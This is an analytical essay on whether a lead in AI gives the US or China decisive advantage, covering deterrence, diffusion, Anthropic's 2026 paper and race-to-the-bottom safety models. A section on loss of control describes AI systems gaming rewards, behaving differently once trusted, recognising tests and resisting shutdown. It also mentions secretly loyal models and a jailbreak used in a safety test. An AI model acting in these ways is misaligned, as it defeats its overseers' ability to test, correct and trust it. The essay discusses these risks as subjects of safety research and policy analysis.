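Cyber operations are probably the quickest way to use a lead in AI models, because they need no new factories. Aschenbrenner suggests that even before the first superintelligent systems were widely deployed, they might hack well enough to shut down a military with older technology. Fearon agrees that a country could gain a great deal in the short run if it could find every flaw in its own systems while disabling the enemy's communications, sensors and targeting, but he does not know whether this is realistic. He thinks that if both sides had good hackers, neither could trust its own systems to work, which might make both more reluctant to start a war.

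A cyberattack on command systems would also have mostly temporary effects, so the attacker would have to follow it by using physical force or overthrowing the government. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts generally attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

Aschenbrenner's main example for conventional war is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and its troops, tanks and guns roughly matched or outnumbered those of the American-led coalition. By his count, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks in a ground war of 100 hours. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, mainly in guided weapons, stealth, sensors and tank sights. He thinks superintelligence could compress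 a century of military progress into less than a decade, which would make a lead of one to three years as decisive as the coalition's.

Compressing a century into a decade means progress at ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a lead of two to three years equals the coalition's advantage in the Gulf War, while a lead of six months equals only five years of ordinary military progress. For a six-month lead to match the coalition's advantage, military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner says months could be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion, because they could separate human-level AI from AI far better than humans. That claim depends on a sudden jump in ability, and the Gulf War is not evidence for such jumps.

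The comparison also leaves out how the coalition got its advantage. The United States had spent years building its weapons and training troops to use them, and its forces bombed Iraq for more than five weeks before the ground war began. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that technology produced such one-sided losses only because Iraqi troops were also much less skilled, for example at preparing their positions. If he is right, the same weapons would have achieved less against a more skilled army.

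Fearon thinks better AI could decide smaller contests. Azerbaijan used drones to help it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Ukraine used them to stall Russian advances. A country with better AI targeting might take or hold territory that its opponent values less than survival. He gives the example of a Chinese attempt to disable American forces, whose bases and ships are already vulnerable to missiles, at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he expects AI to favour the defender overall, because an attacker must cross open ground, exposed to better sensors and more accurate fire.

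### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, and it could destroy American cities even while losing on the battlefield. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would remove this protection as well. Improved sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, and millions of mouse-sized drones could sneak into the country and sabotage its weapons. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

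AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* lists what an attacker would have to do simultaneously to disarm a nuclear rival. It would have to stop the defender from launching its missiles on warning, before the first warhead lands. It would have to track the defender's submarines in real time and destroy them all within minutes, since each can carry many warheads. It would also have to find the mobile launchers that China and Russia can disperse in a crisis.

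A first strike must be almost perfect to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Suppose a country has 300 weapons that can reach its rival, and the rival's strike has a 99% chance of destroying each one. On average three would survive, and the chance that none would is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Even at 99.9% per weapon, the chance of destroying them all is only 74%. Missile defence improves the attacker's odds because it has to stop only the surviving weapons. A strike that destroyed 95% of the weapons would leave 15, and a defence that stopped 90% of those would let one or two through.

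These figures are based on the assumption that each weapon's fate is independent of the others', which is probably wrong. An attack on the network that carries launch orders could disable many weapons together, and one mistaken assumption in the attacker's plan could save just as many. Leaders would also have to trust their estimate of the odds without having tested the whole operation, a problem to which Fearon gives great weight. AI could run better simulations, but nobody could check them against a real case.

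Fearon also describes many ways for the defender to respond. It could disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, build decoys, and choose routes or launch times at random so that no amount of intelligence could predict them. If submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake. A state that feared perfect missile defence could hide nuclear devices near its enemy's ports or smuggle them into the enemy's cities. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop. Fearon's argument does not require the defender to have AGI, because several of these measures use existing technology.

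IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* makes a similar point about Aschenbrenner's miniature drones. Using them to block missile launchers with small explosions would be unlikely to succeed completely and might leave dozens of warheads usable. Fearon makes an exception for AI that could reliably control the minds of generals and political leaders. He sees no defence against that, though he adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems.

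Fearon's case is weakest on timing. New submarines and delivery systems take years to build, and a rapid intelligence explosion might not leave enough time. Pimpale observes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that in peacetime most nuclear weapons sit in silos, ports, airfields and garrisons whose locations are known, so a surprise attack might face only a handful of hidden submarines. The defender can fairly quickly send more submarines to sea and disperse its launchers, but this increases the danger of an accident. The attacker would also need time to build huge numbers of drones, sensors and interceptors, preferably without the defender noticing. Fearon's argument therefore seems stronger if the lead lasts months, and Aschenbrenner's becomes more plausible if a lead of several years coincides with an explosion in industrial production.

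Even if deterrence holds, a lead in AI affects what the two countries can demand of each other. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the issue can outbid a stronger opponent. Better conventional forces would therefore help the United States most in disputes that matter about equally to both countries, and least when the Chinese government's survival is at stake.

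Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare, conclude that the race for AGI matters less than its effect on deterrence. They think the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone will be in grave danger, whoever wins, if it does not. Someone who trusted the winner to use its power well might reject the second claim, but would still need to explain how the world would get through the period when deterrence was failing.

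### Does it matter who invents first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power much more by spreading a new technology through their economies than by inventing it first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studies general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which improve many industries. Around 1900, Germany led in advanced chemicals, but the United States used machine tools more widely across its industries and became the leading economy. Later in the twentieth century, Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips, but American firms did more to spread computers through the rest of the economy. Ding attributes the difference largely to the supply of ordinary engineers who could apply the technology, which depended more on broad technical education than on a few leading laboratories.

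Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and each lasted decades. CSET's *National Power After AI* likewise describes industrialisation as a series of waves that mattered for their eventual size rather than their speed. If AI follows the same pattern, a six-month lead in models will hardly affect which country is stronger in 2050.

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, makes a similar argument about the present in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He writes that an edge in models, chips, world markets or robots does not automatically bring an edge in the others. American firms have far more compute, but the two countries' best models already differ little at drafting text, routine programming and customer service. He therefore expects "asymmetric bipolarity," in which the United States leads in advanced AI services while China spreads cheaper AI around the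 world and builds it into machines and factories. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count five races between the countries, including innovation, adoption by security agencies and adoption across the economy.

People who accept Ding's theory can still disagree about which country it favours. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may be years ahead in deployment, citing its use of AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding has argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it. If he is right, the United States has a second advantage under his theory.

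Armed forces often take even longer than companies to absorb new tools. Britain first used tanks in 1916, but Germany used them to defeat France in 1940, when the French army had at least as many. The German army had worked out how to combine tanks with aircraft and radio. The US government chose the design for the F-35 fighter in 2001, but the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. War can shorten these delays considerably. Ukrainian units, for example, have changed their drones and tactics within months.

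A country can lose its lead in AI weapons if it takes longer than its rival to field them. If the United States developed an AI weapon six months before China but took five years to field it, and China took four, China would have the weapon first. If both took equally long, the United States would keep its six-month lead. With delays this long, a difference in how well the two armies adapt can outweigh any lead in models that current measurements show.

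The strongest reason to think a short lead in AI could still matter is that advanced AI could speed up its own adoption. A factory that switched to electricity had to buy motors and rearrange its machines, but an AI system able to do a remote worker's job could use the same software and take the same instructions as the person it replaced. It could also write the programs that connect it to old systems, redesign production lines and train staff. If AI cut the time to field a weapon from five years to ten months in one country and eight months in the other, the two armies' fielding times would differ by only two months, and a six-month lead in models would matter again.

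This reply is convincing for software and office work, but less so where people must build things or agree on them. Sytsma estimates that data centres take about one to five and a half years to build. Fearon argues that even a brilliant idea for a drone swarm needs factories, supply chains and thousands of decisions by organisations that want different things. AI might design the swarm in an afternoon without resolving those organisations' disagreements. Authoritarian governments may overrule objections more easily, but they can also impose bad plans.

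### What a lead of months could achieve

A lead of months in AI models would be decisive only if four conditions all held. AI would have to speed up research enormously, the rival would have to fail to copy the results, and the leader would have to be able to use them without years of construction. Against China, the leader would also have to neutralise nearly every Chinese nuclear weapon, or convince China's leaders that it could. If each condition had a one-in-three chance of holding once the previous ones did, the chance of all four holding would be about 1%. If each had an 80% chance, it would be 41%. These figures are invented, but they show how people who disagree moderately about each condition can disagree enormously about whether a lead would bring decisive strategic advantage. Even a 1% chance might justify considerable effort, given the stakes.

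A short lead could be useful under much weaker conditions. The leader could find and fix flaws in its own software before its rival learned to exploit them, and could spy more effectively in the meantime. It could also improve its existing drones, sensors and missiles by updating their software, which might matter in a short war over Taiwan. These advantages would last longer if the leader also had far more compute, since it could run more copies of its models and keep improving them while the rival waited for chips.

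The same lead would be nearly worthless if progress stayed steady, the rival copied new models quickly, and both countries needed years to put those models to use. It would also be worth little in a confrontation if the leader could not tell how far ahead it was. A president would be unlikely to risk war with China based on a six-month lead if estimates of it ranged from two to nine months, depending on the test.

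## Does it matter which country leads?

Anthropic made the fullest recent argument for an American lead in a May 2026 paper, where it proposed that US models be 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. The company expects transformative AI, meaning systems able to remake economies and armies, by 2028, and argues that elected governments should be responsible for it.

Anthropic's main worry about a Chinese lead is repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to watch, arrest and sometimes shoot others, and some refuse. Powerful AI could remove that need. Anthropic gives the example of Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei adds that an AI reading billions of conversations could list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had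 never openly said so.

Anthropic also argues that the political system that produces the best AI will shape the rules for its use, and that early access to a dangerous ability is valuable in itself. If a Chinese company had built Mythos first, the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) could have used it to break into American infrastructure. Because an American company built it, Firefox's makers could use it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The paper makes a separate claim about safety, that a close race would make developers less careful.

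The paper then describes two possible versions of 2028.

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| US policy | Closes gaps in export controls, curbs distillation and promotes American AI abroad | Leaves the gaps open or loosens controls |
| Models | US 12 to 24 months ahead, with the gap growing | China a few months behind |
| Adoption | Democracies adopt AI quickly | China uses slightly weaker models more effectively in its economy and army |
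| Cyber | Democracies repair their systems and Chinese hackers lose access | Chinese hackers get into infrastructure in most countries |
| World markets | Chinese firms compete only in a few autocracies | Huawei and Alibaba data centres are common, especially in poorer countries |

In the second scenario, China's models trail American ones by a few months, which is about the lag most researchers measured in 2026. Anthropic is therefore mainly comparing American primacy with near-parity, where the gap is too small for either side to rely on. But the paper's announcement also mentions China overtaking the United States.

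The first scenario would also help Chinese citizens less than it seems. Anthropic expects China to match the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If those models could automate repression, the American lead would delay automated repression in China by a year or two, unless Washington used the time to obtain concessions. The paper expects the United States to gain leverage over Beijing, and mentions AI governance, strategic competition and trade as areas where it could use that leverage.

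The policies Anthropic wants would also help its business by limiting Chinese competitors' access to chips, making its models harder to copy and promoting American AI abroad. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* mentions the company's Pentagon contract and its ties to Palantir, a defence software firm.

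Other technology companies have long used the same argument. According to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, describes an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Unlike many of these companies, Anthropic also asks for binding regulation of its own models. Its commercial interest does not make its claims false, but it is a reason to check them.

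### Ding's objections

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, replied to Anthropic in his newsletter, ChinAI. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he accuses the company of treating seven disputed claims as settled.

Ding begins with the predicted date of transformative AI. Amodei wrote in January 2025 that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the new paper predicts it by 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that AGI is two years away. But a forecast that slips by about a year still has some value, and a reader of the newsletter complains that Ding barely considers the possibility of AI rapidly improving itself. Ding's evidence on that point is an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built software without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. The experiment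 shows that organisations have to adjust to AI, but it is weak evidence of how much cleaning up later systems will need.

Ding also rejects Anthropic's claim that a government could put new military abilities into the field "in weeks, not years." Anthropic bases this claim on a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where Ding thinks people have exaggerated the role of AI in drones. Armies took decades to benefit fully from electricity, mostly through better communications, transport and logistics. Both sides may be partly right, because an army can update a drone's software in weeks but needs much longer to reorganise its supply lines. If Ding is right, a short Chinese lead would be less dangerous, and a short American lead less useful, than Anthropic thinks.

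The second scenario assumes that China will adopt AI faster than the United States once their models are close in capability. Ding replies that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, and that China is worse at sharing technology, facilities and staff between its army and civilian industry. Cloud use is better evidence about the adoption of AI in office software than in robots or ports, where other writers think China is ahead, so this objection weakens Anthropic's assumption but doesn't refute it.

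Ding's objection about norms is stronger. He shares the concern about surveillance, but considers it a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian rule spreading around the world. He cites the Internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who note that the Internet did not liberate China, Russia or Iran. They see no more reason to expect Chinese technology to make a government repressive unless it is already inclined that way. Ding also doubts that AI comes in separate American and Chinese versions. The American company Perplexity has offered its customers Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and a DeepSeek model retrained to remove its censorship. Anyone able to retrain an open-weight model can reject its maker's political rules. But none of this would help people inside China, because the CCP can use AI against them without exporting it.

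Ding partly accepts Anthropic's argument about first access to a model like Mythos. Chinese regulations may require companies to report software flaws to the government, but they do not make clear who must report or how serious a flaw must be. He is also unconvinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders. He says Anthropic is poorly placed to accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models because it paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated half a million books. This charge of hypocrisy has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies copied the models. His last objection is that a large lead may not make AI safer.

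### How bad would Chinese dominance be?

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues, but finds that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks which abilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. These are reasonable questions, because a Chinese lead of a few months in models would face the same obstacles as an American one, including copying, slow deployment and the other side's nuclear weapons. Such a lead could still hurt the United States in cyber operations or in a war over Taiwan. The most alarming predictions, however, are about Chinese dominance, in which the CCP would have a decisive strategic advantage.

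Uyghurs, Tibetans and Chinese dissidents would probably lose the most, because the Chinese Communist Party already represses them and no foreign government could then object effectively. Taiwan would very likely lose its democracy. In Hong Kong, the authorities used the 2020 national security law to jail, exile or silence most of the opposition within a few years. The effect on people in Brazil or Kenya is harder to predict. Beijing might govern them closely, or it might demand only that they obey it on trade and territory and stop criticizing China.

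Some writers are less alarmed because they judge the outcome by the average welfare of everyone who would ever live under it. They reason that the CCP represses speech mainly because it fears losing power. If AI made rebellion impossible, the party might tolerate criticism and punish only violence. AI could also make most people rich and make central planning work well enough to avoid disasters such as the Great Leap Forward, in which tens of millions starved. If trillions of people live in the future, even terrible persecution in this century would have little effect on the average.

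The prediction about repression is doubtful. Authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control just because it was secure. The Soviet Union and China became less repressive only after Stalin and Mao had died and others had replaced them. AI that kept enforcing a dead leader's orders could prevent even this kind of change. Speech is also less valuable when it can't change anything. People who value rights or democracy for their own sake need not accept the welfare calculation at all.

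Even people who expect life under the CCP to be fairly comfortable can prefer American leadership, because open societies are better at discovering their own moral mistakes. Over several centuries, public argument helped win rights for peasants, women and minorities. A government that nobody could criticise or remove might make its present errors permanent. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and is a liberal democracy, which suggests that the problem is the party's rule and not Chinese culture. This argument favours the United States only if it remains pluralist after it wins.

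Some people who fear uncontrollable AI more than any government offer a separate argument for less alarm. They suggest that the CCP would shut down a dangerous system sooner than Washington would, because the party tolerates no rival for power. Beijing has already put other aims ahead of speed. It turned down Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, apparently to support Chinese chipmakers, and Chinese courts have protected workers whose employers wanted to replace them with AI.

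But protecting jobs or chipmakers is weak evidence that a government would give up a superintelligence. Officials in authoritarian systems also have reasons to hide bad news, as Soviet officials did when they hid the design flaws of Chernobyl-type reactors from their operators. The CCP might even welcome advanced AI as a more loyal enforcer than its own members.

### China's stated aims

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Lovely argues in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* that this was an industrial policy, not a plan to build AGI first. The plan's target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $190 billion by his conversion. A later projection put the 2030 AI market at $155 billion in China and $224 billion in the United States. Lovely is right about the text, although the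 plan also called for closer cooperation between civilian and military AI. The plan also predates the first large chatbots, so it cannot show what Chinese leaders want now.

More recent official statements stress equality between states. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. Xi Jinping has called for a framework of global AI governance among Global South countries. In September 2026, after Amodei warned of the "grave danger" of a Chinese lead, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation served no one's interest, as WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry." The state-run Science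 and Technology Daily had already responded to Anthropic's May paper with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), which faulted the company for not advocating dialogue and cooperation.

A country that is behind has good reason to praise equality, so these statements are weak evidence of what China would do if it were ahead. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng, who does not speak for the government, is more open about competition. He wants China to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt its AI, which he compares to Mao's strategy of surrounding the cities from the countryside. But he also describes the pursuit of superintelligence as an American obsession and says China prefers specialised systems with practical uses.

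These sources are good evidence that China wants to lead in adoption and world markets, but they contain little evidence of a plan to dominate other countries through AGI. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a government can change its aims once it has more power. American promises of restraint are hard for Beijing to believe for the same reason.

### Could a small group seize power in the United States?

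Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies to democracies too. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours, lawmakers voted to end it. South Korea's Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote to the resistance of citizens and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly. Autonomous drones might have carried out the same orders at once.

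*AI-enabled coups* argues that a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take power, including in established democracies. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and civil servants, but AI could replace many of these workers if it outperformed top experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking. The most likely plotters would be heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects.

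Amodei accepts much of this. He ranks the CCP as the greatest danger, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He wants to arm democracies against autocracies, but compares democracies to an immune system that could attack the body it protects. He also sees gaps in American law. He thinks the government could probably record every conversation held in a public place without violating the Constitution. No agency could have sorted through so many recordings before, but AI could use them to estimate most citizens' loyalties.

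Amodei would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he also proposes that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officials. Such rules would work only if someone could verify the software. A person who helped train a model might secretly make it loyal to himself, and every army or ministry that used the model would then depend on his goodwill.

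The government and the AI companies can restrain each other to some extent. Companies control the models and know best how to use them, while the state has the police and the courts. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the release of dangerous models. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its contractual limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused, the department labelled it a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. One company's refusal restrains the government only partly, because the government can punish the company and turn to other suppliers.

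This mutual restraint could fail when people needed it most. If Washington took over the leading AI projects as superintelligence approached, no independent company would be left to refuse its orders. A company could also become too powerful for the government to control. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, names two major risks from AI, which are loss of control and too much power in the hands of one person or company.

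The United States still has independent courts, competitive elections and a free press, and China has none of them. That makes abuse of AI less likely under American leadership, but how much harm abuse would do depends on how powerful the country is. In a world with several great powers, a coup in Washington would be a disaster mainly for Americans. If the United States dominated the world, the same coup would give the plotters power over everyone, and no other state could shelter their opponents or resist them.

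### How other countries see the two powers

Other governments have reason to worry about dominance by either the US or China. Kumari, writing in an Indian newspaper, warns that these governments could lose influence over the rules for AI if Washington and Beijing treat AI mainly as a race. Gallup finds that more people around the world disapprove than approve of each country's leadership. These polls measure attitudes to current governments, not to AI dominance, but they give little reason to think the world would welcome either winner.

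Both powers have already used economic dependence to apply pressure. China blocked imports from Lithuania in 2021 after Taiwan opened a representative office there under its own name. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, and some of them lost access to bank cards and American online services. A country that ran its hospitals and ministries on either power's AI would be much easier to pressure. Anthropic warns that Chinese data centres would give the CCP influence over the countries that use them, but the American infrastructure it wants to promote would give Washington similar influence.

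These risks matter more to some countries than to others. Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines face Chinese territorial claims or military pressure, so they have strong reasons to prefer American power. A distant country with no such dispute may care more about price and keeping control of its own systems. Open-weight models suit it well because no foreign government can switch off a model running on the country's own computers, though the developer can stop releasing new versions.

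Some Chinese developers have similar fears about American companies. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who imagines a future in which a few companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority and everyone else has weak systems. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the most advanced AI openly and cheaply. DeepSeek benefits from this argument, as Anthropic does from its own, and Chinese companies might also stop sharing their best models if they took the lead.

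Competition between the powers can benefit countries on neither side. During the Cold War, India obtained steel plants from the Soviet Union, West Germany and Britain within a few years. Countries might bargain in the same way for chips, models and data centres. But other countries often suffered violence under a balance that was peaceful for the superpowers, which fought proxy wars in Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan.

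### Better than China, or better than a balance?

Much of the debate combines the claim that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance with the claim that American dominance would be better than neither country dominating. Kumari quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which leaves out the possibility that nobody wins.

The evidence from Xinjiang and Hong Kong strongly supports the claim that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance. That is a reason for the United States to stay strong enough to prevent Chinese dominance, but a balance of power would also prevent it. Supporters of primacy must also show that American dominance is better than a balance of power.

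Amodei warns that even if several powers had equally good AI, each could still repress its own people, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. This is a serious objection to a balance of power, which protects governments from each other but not citizens from their own government. A coalition of democracies with the best AI could contain autocracies and limit their worst abuses. But the coalition would have to be able to overrule a nuclear-armed government and choose to use its power for that purpose. A lead of 12 to 24 months in models would not guarantee either.

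Someone who prefers American dominance to a balance of power might still not want the US to try for dominance. Suppose a person rates American dominance at 70 out of 100, a balance at 65 and Chinese dominance at 20. If an American attempt to dominate had an 80% chance of success and would otherwise end in Chinese dominance, its expected value would be 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20, or 60, which is less than the 65 of a secure balance. The attempt would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 90%.

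If the balance is insecure, attempting American dominance could be the better choice. With a 15% chance that China would break out of the balance and dominate, seeking a balance would be worth about 58 points, less than the attempt at American dominance. With a 10% chance, it would be worth 60.5 points, slightly more than the attempt. Neither calculation includes the risk of war or of losing control of AI.

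The case for American primacy depends more on Amodei's belief that AI may give its leader a runaway advantage than on his criticism of the CCP. People who dislike the CCP as much as he does could still reasonably prefer a balance of power to American dominance, provided the balance could last. If it could not, one country would eventually dominate, and showing that the United States was the better of the two would be enough to justify primacy.

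## Does a lead make the development of AI safer?

Any comparison of American with Chinese dominance assumes that the winner would control its own AI. Many researchers fear a loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend and nobody can stop them. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for good results. Rendall and colleagues explain that a capable system may find unintended ways to earn the reward, or may behave well in training for reasons nobody understands and then differently once people rely on it. Tests can miss this, because the best models often recognise when they are being tested. A system with the wrong goal could be dangerous without hating anyone, because more resources help with almost any goal and being switched off would prevent it from pursuing its own. It would therefore have reason to gather power and resist correction. Researchers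 disagree about how likely this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

Losing control of an advanced AI system could harm every country, whichever one built it. An American lead therefore reduces this danger only if it makes someone more careful.

### Buying time

Alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, takes time. A developer that slows down to do it may lose first place to a rival that does not, unless the developer's lead is large enough. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner therefore proposes to "cash in" parts of the American lead, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by devoting a large share of compute to alignment research. A two-year lead would leave room for either. With a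 two-month lead, he expects that fear of China would drive American developers from human-level AI to vastly smarter systems within months, with no chance to slow down.

Most researchers measured the American lead at four to eight months in 2026, so a six-month delay would use up most or all of it. Giving half of the available compute to alignment research would be like having half as many chips, a setback of roughly four to seven months, although the research could continue for as long as the arrangement lasted. Ordinary safety rules would have a much smaller effect. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would affect the race with China by perhaps 1% or 2%.

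Anthropic adds that a close race pushes companies to release models before checking them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It also argues that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. By its count, only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The test measures whether a model helps people do harm, which is only indirect evidence of whether a developer could keep control of a far more capable system. But a company that neglects misuse, which is the easier problem, may well neglect control too.

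Even a careful leader would not remove the danger for good. If the United States used an 18-month lead to build safe superintelligence and China later reached the same capability without the same precautions, the risk would return unless American developers had shared their methods, could defend everyone against an uncontrolled Chinese system, or had persuaded China to accept safety rules. Aschenbrenner relies mainly on persuasion. In his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, and China would accept because it had no better option. Anthropic likewise thinks talks with China about safety are most promising when the American lead is large. Rendall and colleagues point out that a race hinders such cooperation by encouraging secrecy and making joint safety research harder. Joint research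 would make it more likely that whoever deployed superintelligence first knew how to align it.

The lead also has to belong to the developer that slows down. If the best American company is eight months ahead of China but only one month ahead of another American company, it can pause for only a month before that company catches up. American companies can use the rest of the national lead for safety only if they slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them.

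### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the trade-off between safety and speed. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who succeeds if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

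Suppose everyone knows how capable each team is, and the leading team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The second team can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability s, and this is worth s(1 − e) to the second team. Cutting safety therefore pays when

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e.

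The leader can take precautions only up to Δ/e without letting the second team undercut it. This is its level of safety in equilibrium, where no team gains by changing only its own choice. If Δ/e is greater than 1, the leader can be completely safe.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving the enmity to 0.5 raises the leader's safety to 0.4. With the enmity halved, the second team could win with a safety level of almost 0.2, for an expected payoff of almost 0.2. If it lost, the leader would have a 0.4 chance of success, which is worth half as much to the second team as its own success, so its payoff would be 0.2. It therefore gains nothing by cutting corners. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could get almost 0.4 by winning and only 0.3 by losing, so it would cut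 corners. The table gives the leader's safety for other combinations.

| Capability lead | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |

Less hostility can thus substitute for a larger lead, so a country can make AI more dangerous by pursuing a lead in ways that antagonise its rival. If tighter export controls raised the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but also raised enmity from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall slightly, from 0.4 to 0.375.

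Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation depends only on the second-place team's. If the United States is ahead, China's dread of an American victory limits how cautious the United States will be. A credible promise to leave China alone would then make American AI safer, even if Americans feared a Chinese victory as much as before. Such a promise is hard to make, and China's fear may be well founded. Enmity in this model is a judgement about what the winner would do, so friendlier language alone would not reduce it much.

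In the model, disaster is also less likely with fewer competitors. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers the two-team figure to 42%. More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can increase the risk. If neither of the two teams knew anything about its own or the other's capability, the chance of disaster at an enmity of 1 would be 50% instead of 67%, because neither would see a rival close behind. By this reasoning, public rankings of AI models might encourage recklessness, although Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can also make it harder to build trust.

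These percentages are not estimates of the real risk. In the model, each team chooses its level of safety once, whereas real developers react to each other for years, learn how to make systems safer and steal each other's work. The teams also know exactly how dangerous their choices are, which no real developer does. The formula assumes a second team will not bluff by taking risks it would regret if it won. Most importantly, the model excludes enmity above 1, which would mean a team preferred disaster to its rival's success. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, much as some people in the Cold War said they would rather be dead than Red.

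### When a larger lead is more dangerous

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead never makes the leader less careful. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a larger lead can still make the race as a whole more dangerous. In its model, two states gradually learn about a new technology. In each round, a state can wait to learn more or use some version of the technology. A more powerful version gives the state a better chance of winning but increases the risk of a disaster for both sides. A state that learns enough can eventually use the technology without risk.

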